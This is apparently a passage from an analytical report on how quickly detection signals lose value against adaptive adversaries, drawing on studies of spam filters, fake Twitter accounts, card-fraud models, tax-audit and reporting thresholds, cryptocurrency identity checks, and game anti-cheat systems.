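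They then looked only at the rules that each release had introduced and counted how many of them an average spam message matched. For five of the six releases, the number fell after the release date. The exception was the 2009 release, which was probably too new to show a decline. Rules from the 2002 release declined more slowly than the others.

For each message, the researchers identified which of the six releases had the most rules matching it. The most striking result was for release 3.2.0, from January 2007, which was the best match for more than 65% of the spam from 2006 but less than 30% of the spam from 2007. Spammers seem to have abandoned their methods within months.

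But this measure exaggerates the loss. It compares releases with each other, and the developers of the 2009 release had seen the spam of 2007 and 2008 when they wrote its rules. A message from 2007 that matched ten rules in release 3.2.0 and eleven in the 2009 release would count against release 3.2.0, even if both releases caught it easily.

Another part of the study comes closer to measuring recall. The researchers recorded whether each release's rules pushed a message over the threshold of 5, and grouped messages that the releases treated alike. Release 3.2.0 caught 98% of "classical" spam, which probably included messages with the undisguised word "Viagra". Classical spam still made up about 20% of all spam in early 2010. Almost 50% belonged to a type that had become common around 2004. Older releases had mostly missed this type, but release 3.2.0 caught practically all of it.

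Together, these figures imply that the rules of January 2007 would still have caught roughly 70% of spam three years later. Even if they caught all spam at first, their recall had not halved by then, so the ruleset's half-life was more than three years. This estimate is rough because the catch rates are averages over the entire archive, and spam traps may not receive the same mix of spam as real inboxes. Still, it suggests that most spammers did little to evade a filter that anyone could download and test.

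Some spammers did change, or new ones took their place. A type of spam that got past every filter release before 2009 made up less than 10% of messages each year until 2007, then its share grew. Calais Guerra and colleagues concluded that spam in any year comes from several generations of spammers, some using new techniques and some using old software. A few old techniques may also have come back. The share of spam that release 3.2.0 matched best rose again in 2010, after the developers removed 253 of its rules. This fits the cycles in Dalvi and colleagues' simulated game, where spammers returned to a trick after the filter stopped checking for it.

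Individual techniques had very different fates. The table shows how often some of them appeared in spam before and after the release that first detected them:

| What the rule looked for | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Fake Outlook message ID | 23% | 1% |
| Invalid date | 23% | 4% |
| Subject line in capitals | 13% | 1% |
| Message in HTML only | 28% | 18% |
| Sender's name mentions drugs | 1% | 8% |
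| Sending computer's name is four numbers | 2% | 9% |
| Illegal characters in the subject line | 1% | 5% |

The techniques that nearly disappeared were mostly mistakes or habits that were easy to fix. Once a programmer corrects an invalid date in spam software, every spammer who upgrades gets the correction. Five of the ten growing techniques that Calais Guerra and colleagues list concern the name that a sending computer gives when it connects to a mail server. Spammers had moved to botnets, networks of hijacked computers that mostly belonged to ordinary consumers, and at least one operator rented these out for 3 dollars per computer per month. The odd names probably spread along with the botnets, whose low price helped spammers more than one more matching rule hurt them.

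These are the extreme cases, and each percentage is an average over all the years before or after a release. The averages show which features faded, but they can't be used to calculate half-lives.

### Extinction and coexistence

Calais Guerra and colleagues took the names for these two outcomes from Calton Pu and Steve Webb, who studied an earlier part of the record in 2006. Pu and Webb called it extinction when use of a technique fell to zero or nearly zero during the study, and coexistence when spammers kept using a technique even though filters could detect it. Of the 495 SpamAssassin rules they examined, 48% showed extinction, 13% showed coexistence, and 39% fluctuated or showed a mixture of patterns.

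When Irwin and Friedman repeated the exercise on mail that had reached servers in South Africa between 2003 and 2007, they got 51% extinction, 31% coexistence and 18% mixed. The extinction figure is similar to Pu and Webb's, but the two aren't directly comparable, because Pu and Webb hadn't published their exact criteria and Irwin and Friedman had to invent their own. They set aside the rules whose monthly share fluctuated a lot. Each remaining rule gained points for months in which it matched some spam and lost points for months in which it matched none, and a rule with zero points or fewer counted as extinct.

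By that definition, a rule that never matched a message also counted as extinct, even though spammers had never used the technique in that mail. A rule with no matches in the final month could not count as coexisting, however often it had matched before. The two studies also used different versions of SpamAssassin, which shared only 383 rules. Many techniques probably came and went within a few years, but the evidence does not establish that half of all signals go extinct.

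The researcher Terry Sullivan looked at whole messages rather than single rules and saw much less change. Sullivan's *Update from the Analysis & Characterization Group* (2003), sent to the mailing list of the Anti-Spam Research Group (ASRG), described about 2,500 spam messages from two and a half years. Sullivan found that spammers changed tactics at a pace closer to "glacial" than to rapid, contrary to what many people in the field believed. Long quiet periods alternated with bursts of change.

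Sullivan ran SpamAssassin's rules on all the messages and compressed the results into two composite features, which together kept 86% of the information. One composite, which accounted for 70%, stayed the same over time, while the other, which accounted for 16%, changed. The messages apparently came from one person's collection. In *Re*, a post to a mailing list for filter developers, Juntunen (2004) mentions having saved all incoming spam since late 2000 and given the results to Sullivan. The single source may matter less than it seems, since Sullivan's group had also found that everyone received much the same spam.

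More importantly, spammers can evade a filter even when the average message changes slowly. A spammer whose message scores 5.4 needs to lose only half a point, which would barely show up in a composite of hundreds of rules. Sullivan's approach also couldn't detect new tricks that SpamAssassin had no rule for.

### How much would have declined anyway?

Developers write rules after looking at recent spam, so they tend to notice a pattern when it is common. Ordinary concept drift, like the passing fashions in Fawcett's archive, would have made many of these patterns rarer anyway. In Microsoft's *How long does a spam run last, anyways?* (2006), an employee who worked on spam filtering recalled a flood of messages in September 2004 with the subject line "Dan Rather must be fired!", about a television news anchor. That run lasted nine days, and others usually lasted about a week.

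If a developer had written a rule for the nine-day run on its third day, the rule would have been useless a week later. This may explain some of the rapid losses Wilton noticed, but it wouldn't explain why posted rules did worse than other rules, if they really did.

The same problem affects the results for release 3.2.0. All the releases except the oldest, which had no earlier one to compete with, did best on spam from the year before they came out. Spammers in 2006 can't have been reacting to a filter that came out in 2007. Performance peaked then because the developers had fitted the rules to the spam they already had, so some decline afterwards was likely whatever spammers did.

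Over longer periods, spam changed with the market. Wang, Irani and Pu analyzed 5.1 million messages from Guenter's archive in *A Study on Evolution of Email Spam Over Fifteen Years* (2013). Business news was the most common topic until 2004, and the topics that later replaced it included software, adult products, free offers and medicines. By 2013, the most common topic was account information, often in fake notices from social networks. Spammers would have had good reason to imitate social networks once they were widely used, even without filters. Wang and colleagues suspected that filters drove some other changes, such as the growing use of disguised links, but they didn't check whether the dates matched changes to any particular filter.

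One way to estimate this background drift is to train a filter on old archived mail and test it on newer archived mail. Spammers can't have reacted to the filter, because it didn't exist when they sent the mail. By 2007, filter developers had seen filters trained on recent spam do much better than filters trained on mail only a few weeks old. Martins da Cruz and Cormack examined this more carefully in *Using old Spam and Ham Samples to Train Email Filters* (2009). They used eight months of one person's mail and eleven months of another's, trained a filter on one month at a time, and tested it on the most recent month.

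Error was measured as the chance that the filter would rate a random legitimate message as more spam-like than a random spam message. For one recipient, it rose from 0.02% with fresh training mail to between 0.1% and 0.2% with training mail six or seven months old. For the other, it rose from about 0.015% to 0.025% over about ten months, which could be due to chance. The first increase is large relative to its starting point, but a filter with an error of 0.2% still separates spam from legitimate mail very well.

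The experiment also showed that a study can mistake the age of its data for decay if its spam and legitimate mail come from different periods. When Martins da Cruz and Cormack trained a filter on old legitimate mail and new spam, it at first did worse than one trained entirely on old mail. It had learned to recognize new messages rather than spam, using dates, daylight saving time and the names of mail servers. Most of the problem went away when they removed these clues.

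Old training mail raised the error most when the filter was given only the body of each message. The error rose from 0.02% to 0.1% for one recipient and from 0.6% to 1.7% for the other. The headers, which record how a message traveled, seemed to change more slowly. Martins da Cruz and Cormack suggested that spammers kept rewriting their text but still sent it through the same kind of botnets.

All of this mail is older than today's language models, which can easily reword every copy of a message, so signals in the wording of spam probably last even less time now. AI-written text does much less to hide how a message was sent.

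### Reactions at Hotmail

The best evidence that spammers reacted to filters comes from Hotmail, Microsoft's webmail service. Microsoft trained its first filters on mail that 20 users had labeled by hand, then left the filters unchanged for many months. Words like "free" and "money" remained good signs of spam for a long time. Once filters became common, spammers learned which words to avoid and which innocent ones to add. Microsoft needed much more data to keep up, and *Filtering Spam E-mail on a Global Scale* (Hulten, Goodman and Rounthwaite) describes junk mail collected from a hundred thousand volunteer Hotmail users.

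In 2003, 5% of the spam sent to Hotmail disguised words by writing ordinary letters as numerical codes, which a mail program turns back into letters on the screen. Legitimate senders rarely do this, so it was easy to detect. Spammers stopped soon after Microsoft and others began looking for it, and by 2004 its share had fallen to 0%. Spammers also broke up suspicious words with invisible formatting. This trick had many variants, some hard to detect, and its share rose from 7% to 15% over the same year.

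This pair of figures is more informative than a decline alone. Both tricks served the same purpose in the same market, so a change in what spammers were selling can't easily explain why one vanished while the other doubled. The obvious difference between the tricks is how well filters could detect them. But the evidence covers only two tricks, with one figure a year for each, and a new version of a popular sending program might have replaced one with the other for reasons unrelated to filters.

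In the SpamAssassin data, Pu and Webb saw disguises based on HTML, the formatting language of web pages and many emails, decline slowly from the end of 2003. They attributed the decline to filters, and Calais Guerra and colleagues thought the history of SpamAssassin's rules confirmed this. But the relevant rules first appeared in release 3.0.0, in 2004, after the decline had begun. If spammers were reacting to a filter, it was probably a bigger one, such as Hotmail's.

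Microsoft also had techniques that worked well on a broad range of stored mail, but spammers adapted within a week after Hotmail deployed them. Ordinary drift is unlikely to have defeated them all in one week, because they had coped with many different periods in the tests. But once the techniques were live, spammers could open Hotmail accounts, send themselves trial messages until one got through, and watch those accounts while they sent the rest. Microsoft didn't report how many techniques failed this way or how much recall they lost, so the week is the spammers' response time and can't be used as a half-life for the techniques.

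Spammers may not have made much progress overall. When researchers tested old and new filters on old and new mail, the age of the mail made no material difference to how well the filters worked. Spammers may just have been rotating through a stock of tricks.

### Fake accounts on Twitter

Many spammers on social networks buy accounts from sellers who specialize in getting past registration checks. Thomas, McCoy and colleagues (2013), in *Trafficking Fraudulent Accounts*, bought Twitter accounts from 27 sellers over ten months and used them to train a classifier to detect traces of automated registration. The classifier identified several million more accounts, and Twitter disabled 95% of them. Of the accounts the researchers bought immediately afterward, 90% were suspended on delivery. Of those they bought two weeks later, 54% were.

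Taken at face value, the drop implies a half-life of 19 days, but it mostly shows how fast the sellers could restock. Twitter had applied the classifier to existing accounts, and the sellers soon had new ones to offer. Only running the same classifier on the new accounts would show whether the sellers had also learned to hide the traces.

Yang, Harkreader and Gu (2011), in *Die Free or Live Hard?*, looked more directly for evasion by Twitter spammers. Earlier researchers had published features that distinguish spam accounts, including their number of followers and the similarity of their posts. Yang and colleagues found that the spammers missed by detectors using these features had more followers and posts than spammers in general. They also described a market where anyone could buy followers, and recommended features based on an account's position in the wider network, which a spammer can't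 change as cheaply.

Their comparison can't show that the missed spammers had changed in response to the published research. A detector that looks for accounts with few followers misses spammers with many, including those who had many all along. To show adaptation, researchers would have to follow the same accounts, or at least the same sellers, from before publication to some time after.

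## How do fraudsters and tax evaders respond to known triggers?

Researchers who study financial crime can sometimes make the before-and-after comparison that is missing for spam and fake accounts. Banks keep their card-fraud models secret, so fraudsters learn about them mainly by seeing which payments go through. By contrast, the exact amounts that trigger scrutiny under tax and money-laundering rules are public, so anyone can see what to avoid, and researchers can estimate how many people do.

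### Card fraud and late labels

*Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2018) describes how a bank can score every card transaction for fraud. The bank turns each transaction into a list of numbers $x$ that encode details such as the amount and the payment terminal. It trains a classifier on past transactions labeled as fraudulent or genuine, then uses it to estimate the probability that a new transaction is fraudulent.

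Fraud labels arrive at very different speeds. *On some studies of Fraud Detection Pipeline and related issues* (2022) points out that investigators can check only a few of the alerts. Those checks give quick feedback, but other frauds come to light when customers notice a strange charge, and some customers rarely read their statements. In a real detection system described in *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2022), only 1% of the defrauded cards were blocked within an hour of the first fraud and 30% within a day, though a large majority were blocked within a week to ten days. More than 90% of the affected accounts had another transaction within a day, so a model that also uses later transactions has more information well before most labels arrive.

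Labels for genuine transactions take longer to arrive because customers don't report that a payment was fine. According to *Evaluating the Efficacy of Instance Incremental vs. Batch Learning* (2024), most of these labels arrive only after a fixed period. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) notes that payment companies commonly use observation windows of 120 days or more to evaluate fraud models.

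Dal Pozzolo and colleagues proposed a learning strategy that uses both the quick feedback and the late labels. In the version that *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection* describes, one classifier learns from investigators' recent checks and another from older transactions with late labels. The system takes a weighted average of their estimates:

$$P(\text{fraud}\mid x) = w\,P_{\text{feedback}}(\text{fraud}\mid x) + (1-w)\,P_{\text{delayed}}(\text{fraud}\mid x)$$

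If the feedback classifier gives a transaction a 70% chance of being fraudulent, the delayed classifier gives it 20%, and the weight $w$ is 0.5, the combined estimate is 45%. The feedback classifier matters most when fraud is changing, because the delayed classifier always learns from older transactions.

The half-life formula gives a sense of what the delay costs. If a bank trains on labels that are $d$ days old, the model has already lost part of its recall on the day it goes live, and average recall falls by a factor of $2^{-d/h}$. With an initial recall of 80% and a weekly refresh, average recall would be:

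| Half-life | No delay | Labels 10 days old | Labels 120 days old |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 68% | 41% | under 1% |
| 60 days | 77% | 68% | 19% |
| 180 days | 79% | 76% | 50% |

For a signal with a 14-day half-life, refreshing the model weekly with labels that arrive ten days late works slightly worse than refreshing it every 28 days with no delay. In the table, the bank knows nothing about newer fraud. This assumption is too pessimistic, because 30% of defrauded cards are blocked within a day. But if a bank waited for every label, its model would be trained on outdated fraud.

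Quick feedback is also incomplete. Investigators check transactions that the model has flagged, so their feedback leaves out fraudsters who learn to stay below the alert threshold. The bank finds out about this fraud only when customers complain.

Some companies try to estimate a model's performance without labels, from the model's own confidence. This works if the model is well calibrated, meaning that about 10% of the transactions it scores at 10% really are fraudulent. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* warns that concept drift spoils the calibration and typically makes the estimates too high. The method is therefore least reliable when fraud patterns are changing, which is when a bank most needs to know how well its model performs.

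### How much of the drift comes from fraudsters?

None of these measurements shows how much of the drift fraudsters caused, but a bank can rule out some other causes. If it leaves a model and its threshold unchanged, recall depends only on what fraudulent transactions look like, and the false-positive rate depends only on what genuine ones look like. Customers who start shopping abroad may therefore set off more false alarms, but they don't make the model miss more fraud. This doesn't hold if the model compares each purchase with the cardholder's habits, because a change in those habits can make a fraudulent purchase stand out less.

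A fall in recall therefore mostly means that fraud has changed, though not necessarily to evade the model. A data breach can put a different kind of card on the market, and thieves follow shoppers to new stores and payment methods. Retraining helps whether or not fraudsters were evading the old model, so its success doesn't show that they were. A bank could test for evasion by comparing the features its model uses with similar ones it doesn't use, but outsiders can't do this while the model is secret. This is one reason published thresholds have produced better evidence.

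### Bunching below a line

When a rule applies only above a certain amount, people who want to avoid it have a reason to stay just below. Economists call the resulting pile-up bunching, and its size shows how strongly people respond. Suppose that without the rule, about 50 firms would report revenue in each 10,000-euro band around 6 million euros. If the bands just below the line hold 600 more firms than expected, and the bands above it are missing about as many, the extra firms probably came from above. With $B$ for the excess and $g_0$ for the expected number per band, the estimate is

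$$b = \frac{B}{g_0} = \frac{600}{50} = 12 \text{ bands}$$

or 120,000 euros. This is the average cut in reported revenue among firms that would otherwise have been a little above the line, including those that didn't react. To find the expected number, economists fit a smooth curve to the data away from the line and extend it across the gap.

In *Under the Radar*, Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez (2018) applied this method to a special unit of the Spanish tax authority that monitors firms with more than about 6 million euros in revenue. Firms above and below this threshold face the same taxes and reporting duties, but the unit has more auditors per firm, and its auditors are better qualified on average. The data covered 285,570 annual reports from 1995 to 2007 by firms with revenue between 3 and 9 million euros.

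The average cut was about 121,000 euros, or 2% of revenue. Other reasonable ways of fitting the curve gave averages of 106,000 to 151,000 euros. When Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez adjusted for firms that could not easily respond, the estimate rose to 382,000 euros, with an upper bound of about 520,000.

The adjustment also shows that only about a third of the firms just above the line moved below it (121,000 / 382,000 = 0.32). The others stayed above it and faced closer monitoring, even though reporting slightly less revenue would have spared them. Some may have been honest, and others may have found it hard to hide revenue. The rule was not obscure, since the unit already supervised 11,107 firms in 1995.

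The response also didn't grow over time. The adjusted estimate was 257,000 euros in 1995 and 305,000 in 2007, and it fluctuated in between with no clear trend. If firms had gradually learned to avoid the threshold, the bunching should have increased. Firms that were willing and able to respond seem to have done so almost immediately, and the rest never did. An exponential half-life would describe this badly, because the signal lost some of its value at the start and then stopped decaying. The data begin in the year the unit opened, so they can't show how many firms stayed below the threshold before the unit existed.

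The bunching continued after the euro turned the line from 1 billion pesetas into 6.01 million euros, which counts against the explanation that firms just like round numbers. Firms also did not bunch at a separate line for a lower corporate tax rate, except in 2004, when the two lines coincided. Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez found it remarkable that firms ignored such a large tax cut but avoided auditors. However, the five-point cut applied only to roughly the first 90,000 euros of profit, and later 120,000, so firms may have ignored it because it was worth at most about 4,500 to 6,000 euros a year.

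Firms responded more strongly when auditors could check their sales more easily. When a firm sells to other businesses, its customers record the purchase to claim it as an expense, so auditors can compare both sides. Cash sales to the public leave much less evidence. Specialized construction firms cut reported revenue by an average of 203,000 euros and wholesalers by 138,000, compared with 81,000 for retailers. This fits the cost inequality, because firms with traceable sales had more to gain by avoiding the unit, whose audits raised their chance of detection more.

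Most of the bunching firms probably hid revenue rather than sold less. Just below the line, spending on materials was unusually high relative to reported revenue, as it would be if firms made goods and left some sales off the books. Reported wages were unusually low, which fits firms that also paid some workers unofficially. Evaders could therefore partly control the reported revenue that was used to monitor them.

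### When a published line raises compliance

Italy's tax authority gave small businesses software that calculated how much revenue it expected from a firm with their characteristics. Firms that declared at least that much were exempt from audits under the scheme. Di Gregorio and Paradisi (2022), in *Audit Rule Disclosure and Tax Compliance*, studied 26.6 million files from the scheme and found many firms bunching at the expected figure. They estimated that publishing this threshold raised declared revenue by 6.3% to 7.7% on average, compared with keeping it secret.

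Publication let firms that would have declared more safely come down to the line, but the firms that moved up to it more than made up for this. The comparison with secrecy comes from a model, since nobody observed the same firms under a secret rule. A reform that began in 2011 provides more direct evidence. It widened the difference in audit risk at the line, and reported profits in the affected sectors rose by 16.2% on average over six years. A later version of *Audit Rule Disclosure and Tax Compliance*, by Di Gregorio, Paradisi and Sartori, derives conditions under which such a line can do better than an undisclosed rule with the same audit risk for everyone.

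The easiest way to avoid scrutiny in Spain was to report less revenue, whereas in Italy it was to report more, as the tax authority wanted. Italian firms could still evade tax on revenue above the expected figure, so compliance was partial. The rule also worked better because firms learned the figure from the software only after the business year had ended, when they could no longer adjust what they produced, and because claiming higher costs raised the figure.

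### Splitting cash deposits

American banks must report cash deposits of more than 10,000 dollars to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the Treasury bureau that fights money laundering. Depositors can avoid a report by splitting the money into smaller deposits, which is called structuring. According to an article in the Lincoln Daily News archive, Congress made structuring a crime in the 1980s because drug traffickers in Miami were sending large groups of people, called "smurfs", from bank to bank to make small deposits. The penalty is up to five years in prison and forfeiture of the money.

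Because of the ban, splitting deposits to stay under the reporting threshold is itself a signal. FinCEN's *Suspicious Activity Reporting Structuring* gives the example of a customer who deposits 9,900 dollars at a time over several days. No single deposit triggers the ordinary report, but the bank should report the series as suspicious if it meets the criteria for such reports. The law forbids the bank to tell the customer about that report. The rule quoted in Wolters Kluwer's *"Structuring" and your obligations with respect to structuring* applies even if the deposits never exceed 10,000 dollars at any one bank on any one day.

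In the cost inequality, the ban adds a term. If $q$ is the chance that someone notices the splitting and $M$ is the loss that follows, splitting is worthwhile only when

$$(p_{\text{old}} - p_{\text{new}})\,L > A + qM$$

Suppose that avoiding the report saves a depositor 8,000 dollars in expected losses and that the extra trips cost 500 dollars. Splitting the deposit is then worth it. If splitting also carries a 20% chance of losing 50,000 dollars, its expected cost rises to 10,500 dollars and the depositor does better to accept the report.

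The second signal is harder to remove than the first, because the number of deposits grows with the sum. FinCEN describes the owner of a limousine business who deposited about 140,000 dollars in roughly 15 visits over five months in 2007. All but two of the deposits were between 9,000 and 9,900 dollars. Depositing 140,000 dollars in amounts of no more than 9,900 dollars takes at least 15 deposits, and depositing a million takes at least 102. A depositor can spread the deposits over more banks, people or months, but all of these add costs and delay.

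The ban may also make the signal more precise. Without it, some honest customers would split deposits to avoid paperwork. Knowing that this is a crime gives them a good reason to stop, so a larger share of those who continue have something to hide. But a shop that takes in 9,500 dollars a week produces the same pattern innocently, so structuring requires an intention to evade the reporting rules. The court convicted the limousine owner over only one transaction and acquitted the owner of another structuring charge. The Justice Department brought 787 structuring cases from 2009 to 2014, or about 130 a year, so the second signal is probably more useful for starting investigations than for convicting people of structuring alone.

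The conference paper *What Happens When You Can No Longer Commingle Your Dirty Cash* (2024) reports that banks and money services saw a significant rise in structuring after many cash-heavy businesses closed in spring 2020. Its explanation is that criminals had been mixing illegal cash with the takings of such businesses and had to fall back on splitting it into smaller transactions. If so, structuring figures were low before the pandemic partly because launderers had a better way to hide their cash. But fraud also surged that spring, so some of the extra structuring may have come from new criminals.

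### Cryptocurrency trades below 1,000 dollars

Many banks restrict access to their customers' transactions, which makes bunching in cash deposits hard to measure, but cryptocurrency exchanges publish their trades. Nershi (2025), in *How strong are international standards in practice?*, collected trades from July 1 to September 3, 2020, soon after many countries had agreed to require identity checks for transactions of 1,000 dollars or euros or more. The final sample covered 22 exchanges. Exchanges that checked identities only above a threshold generally had more trades than expected in the 100 dollars or euros just below it. Exchanges that checked everyone or nobody did not.

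The effect was very large at Coinmetro, an exchange in Estonia, where the excess of trades was about six times the expected number across a range of ten 10-euro bands. Nershi interprets the bunching estimate of 58.8 as nearly 59 times more trades than expected, but the formula divides the excess across all ten bands by the number of trades expected in just one. For whole groups of exchanges, the estimates range from between two and three to eight. If those figures use the same scale, exchanges with a threshold had roughly 20% to 80% more trades than expected in that range.

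The British Virgin Islands introduced a 1,000-dollar threshold on July 10. Among Bitcoin trades there within 250 dollars of the threshold, the share in the 10-dollar band just below it rose by 7.6 percentage points more than on unregulated exchanges. For Ethereum, the figure was 3.4 points. Nothing similar happened at 500 or 1,500 dollars. Since the data end on September 3, customers must have responded within eight weeks. However, the data cover only nine days before the change, and Bitcoin trades already showed some bunching then, perhaps because customers expected the rule.

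The check was free and customers had to pass it only once, so avoiding paperwork is a weak reason to stay below the threshold indefinitely. Some customers probably had illegal money to hide, and others may have valued their privacy. The exchanges could have treated the bunching below the threshold as a second signal, as banks do with structuring. Under international guidance, they were supposed to look for transactions structured to avoid reporting, but the bunching persisted.

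### Homes bought through companies

*The impact of beneficial ownership transparency on illicit purchases of U.S. property* (Collin, Hollenbach and Szakonyi, 2022) describes a reporting rule that FinCEN announced in January 2016 for homes that companies bought without a loan. Title insurers had to identify the people behind the company if the price exceeded $3 million in Manhattan or $1 million in Miami. FinCEN later extended the rule to 22 counties and lowered the threshold to $300,000.

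Hundtofte and Rantala (2018), in *Anonymous Capital Flows and US Housing Markets*, described all-cash purchases by corporations as a way to hold an American asset secretly. They used the reporting orders to test whether buyers who want anonymity affect house prices, and concluded that these purchases fell by about 70%. If this is right, most of these buyers cared a great deal about anonymity, and a reporting duty was enough to drive them away.

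Collin and colleagues used the same underlying data over a longer period and found no lasting effect on the number, value or share of these purchases. They attributed the 70% figure to errors in identifying which buyers were companies. Hundtofte and Rantala had relied on a buyer code that was missing in some places, whereas Collin and colleagues searched buyers' names for terms that indicate, for example, a corporation or trust. Purchases by new companies and by companies registered in secretive states didn't fall overall either, and buyers didn't switch to trusts, which the orders didn't cover.

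A 70% fall across the whole market is also hard to believe because the first order covered only part of it. In Miami, purchases above the order's price threshold made up only 7% of corporate cash purchases by number and 38% by value, so even if all of them had disappeared, the market would have fallen by only those amounts. A 70% fall would have required many buyers of cheaper homes to leave too, although the order didn't apply to them.

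Collin and colleagues found no bunching below the price lines. Their method could have detected it, because they used the same data to confirm earlier findings of bunching at a New York property tax threshold. They argued that the orders failed to deter because nobody saw them enforced: the government had seized no properties and had publicly linked no criminal investigation to the reports. Under the cost inequality, people don't adapt to a published signal if they expect to lose little when they show it.

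Buyers may also have had an easier way to avoid a report than choosing a cheaper home. The first order covered cash and certain kinds of checks, and FinCEN didn't add wire transfers until late 2018. Until then, a company could buy a mansion by wire without triggering a report. That could explain why purchases didn't bunch below the price threshold, even if buyers cared about exposure. It would also mean that the orders missed an unknown share of their targets even though the purchase figures hardly moved.

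### Sharp thresholds and graded scores

A sharp threshold gives people near it a strong reason to make a small change. Suppose a firm's chance of an audit jumps from 5% to 15% at 6 million euros. A firm slightly above the line can cut its chance by 10 percentage points by hiding a few thousand euros. If the chance instead rises steadily from 5% at 4 million to 15% at 8 million, hiding 121,000 euros lowers the chance by only 0.3 points. Every firm in that range has some reason to underreport, but few have much to gain from a small change.

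A graded score has this advantage only if the defender's response is also graded. A card-fraud model produces a probability, but if the bank blocks every payment above 80% and lets the rest through, the fraudster faces a sharp threshold again. The threshold is harder to find because the bank keeps it secret, and the fraudster has a harder time working out what to change because the score depends on many features.

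Nershi proposes checking transactions at random, with a probability that depends on their size. This works especially well against people who split large sums. If an exchange checked 5% of small trades, a customer who made one would have a 5% chance of being checked. Someone who moved 100,000 dollars in trades of 990 dollars would need 102 of them, and the chance of at least one check would be $1 - 0.95^{102}$, or 99.5%. The exchange could publish the 5% figure without revealing which trades it would check. The 99.5% figure assumes that all the trades belong to one customer. A launderer who used 102 accounts under different names could lose one account and keep the rest.

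Replacing a threshold with a graded rule can also make evasion harder to measure. When people bunch below a threshold, defenders can estimate how many are responding to it from the gap above it, where trades or firms are missing, without catching any of them. A graded rule spreads the same evasion thinly across the whole distribution, where defenders could mistake it for ordinary drift.

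## How long do anti-cheat signals last?

Spanish firms had to work out for themselves how to stay below the revenue threshold, but players who want to cheat in online games can buy a cheat. The seller has to keep it working for everyone who paid, so the people who defeat anti-cheat signals often do it for a living.

Most cheats for shooting games are either wallhacks, which show where opponents are even behind walls, or aimbots, which aim for the player. Both usually read data such as opponents' positions from the game's memory on the player's own computer. Because players control their own computers, game companies find it very hard to stop them from running other programs alongside the game.

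Some anti-cheat software runs on those computers too. It checks whether anyone has altered the game's files and looks for cheat programs. It often runs in the kernel, the most privileged part of the operating system, where it can find hidden programs. Other anti-cheat software runs on the company's servers and analyzes how people play. When the company finds a cheater, it usually bans the account, and sometimes also the computer, which it recognizes by the serial numbers of its parts.

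The simplest signals are signatures of known cheats, such as a piece of code or the title of a program's window. These are incidental signals, since a wallhack works just as well under another title. Companies keep these signatures secret, but outsiders find them by taking the anti-cheat software apart. The game-hacking website secret club (2020) published a second analysis of the commercial anti-cheat program BattlEye about 11 months after its first. Between the two analyses, BattlEye had replaced its entire list of suspicious window titles, and its list of banned program names had grown by five. The old titles may have become useless long before the second analysis, or BattlEye may have dropped them because they were no longer secret.

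### Sellers with paying customers

*Anti-Cheat* (Collins, Poulopoulos and colleagues, 2024) studied 80 websites that sell cheats, mostly in Europe and North America. The sites work like ordinary online shops, with customer reviews and credit card payments. They sell subscriptions for $10 to $240 a month, and most have a status page where customers can check whether a cheat currently works. Selling cheats is not a crime in most countries, although game companies have won some copyright lawsuits against sellers.

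Collins and colleagues estimated sales by multiplying each site's visitors by the share of visitors who buy something at a typical online shop, which they put at 0.7% to 4%. This gave 30,000 to 174,000 customers a month and 12.8 to 73.2 million dollars a year across all the sites. The estimate may be low. In one lawsuit, payment records showed that a seller had sold 5,848 cheats for the game Destiny 2 in 19 months, while this method would have estimated at most 3,699.

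*Watching the Watchers*, a 2025 conference talk by Collins, Muench and Chothia, estimates that roughly 174,000 people use cheats from these sites at any time. It puts prices at $12 to $220 a month and the revenue of the top sites at about $5 million a year. The talk doesn't show that the market grew, because 174,000 is the top of the earlier range and the talk reuses the 2023 traffic figures for individual sites.

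Subscriptions give sellers a strong reason to fix a cheat quickly. Suppose a seller has 2,000 customers who each pay 70 dollars a month. The seller takes in about 4,700 dollars a day, and customers will start to leave if the cheat stays broken. A single fix restores service to all 2,000, and none of them needs to know how the old version was detected.

Some cheats never go on general sale. The podcast Darknet Diaries described a seller, a composite based on several conversations, who charged $29.99 for a week's use of a public cheat and reserved private cheats for a few trusted clients. An anti-cheat team usually needs a copy of a cheat to write a signature for it, so private cheats probably go undetected for longer, and a study of cheats on public sale would miss them.

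### A secret check that lasted 13 days

The best-documented lifespan of an anti-cheat signal comes from Valve, which makes Counter-Strike and runs the game store Steam. In February 2014, a Reddit user posted lines of code from Valve Anti-Cheat (VAC) and accused the company of collecting players' browsing history. Two days later, Gabe Newell, the head of Valve, replied on Reddit that Valve seldom discusses VAC because "it creates more opportunities for cheaters to attack the system" (quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Valve Says Its Anti-cheat System Doesn't Spy on Users*). *Game security*, by the security firm NCC Group, also calls obscurity one of the fundamental tools of anti-cheat.

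Newell then explained what the code did. Many players were using paid cheats without paying for them, so sellers had added a licence check. The cheat contacted the seller's server to confirm the purchase. VAC first looked for a cheat. If it found one, it looked for the sellers' licence servers in the computer's DNS cache, a record of the servers the computer has recently looked up. It sent any match to Valve in scrambled form, and Valve checked it again before marking the player for a future ban.

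Fewer than 0.1% of players' computers triggered the second step, which led to 570 cheaters losing access. The check worked for 13 days, until sellers began to manipulate the cache on their customers' computers. Newell treated this as part of a continuing cycle: "New cheats are created all the time, detected, banned, and tweaked" (Rose, 2014, *Gabe Newell gives some rare insight into Valve Anti-Cheat system*).

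The 13 days, like the week at Hotmail, are a response time rather than a half-life. Recall may have stayed high for almost two weeks and then collapsed, as one would expect when a few sellers supply all the cheats.

Valve hadn't announced the check, and bans probably didn't reveal it either. By the time Newell wrote that the 570 cheaters "are being banned", the check had already stopped working. If most of the bans came that late, sellers must have learned about the check some other way. Most likely, somebody read the code, since the Reddit user had extracted some of it. The Reddit post may also have alerted sellers who hadn't noticed the check, but Newell didn't say in his statement whether the workaround came before or after the post.

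The case also shows that hiding a signal can be much easier than giving up the behavior behind it. Sellers needed the licence check to get paid, so they kept contacting the servers and removed the evidence. An abuser only has to do the easier of the two, and evidence on a computer that the abuser controls is usually easy to remove.

A signal that lasts 13 days may still be worth having. Newell said the goal was to make cheats cost more than cheaters and their suppliers could expect to gain. By that standard, a check is useful if it costs Valve less to write than it costs them in lost accounts and repairs to the cheats.

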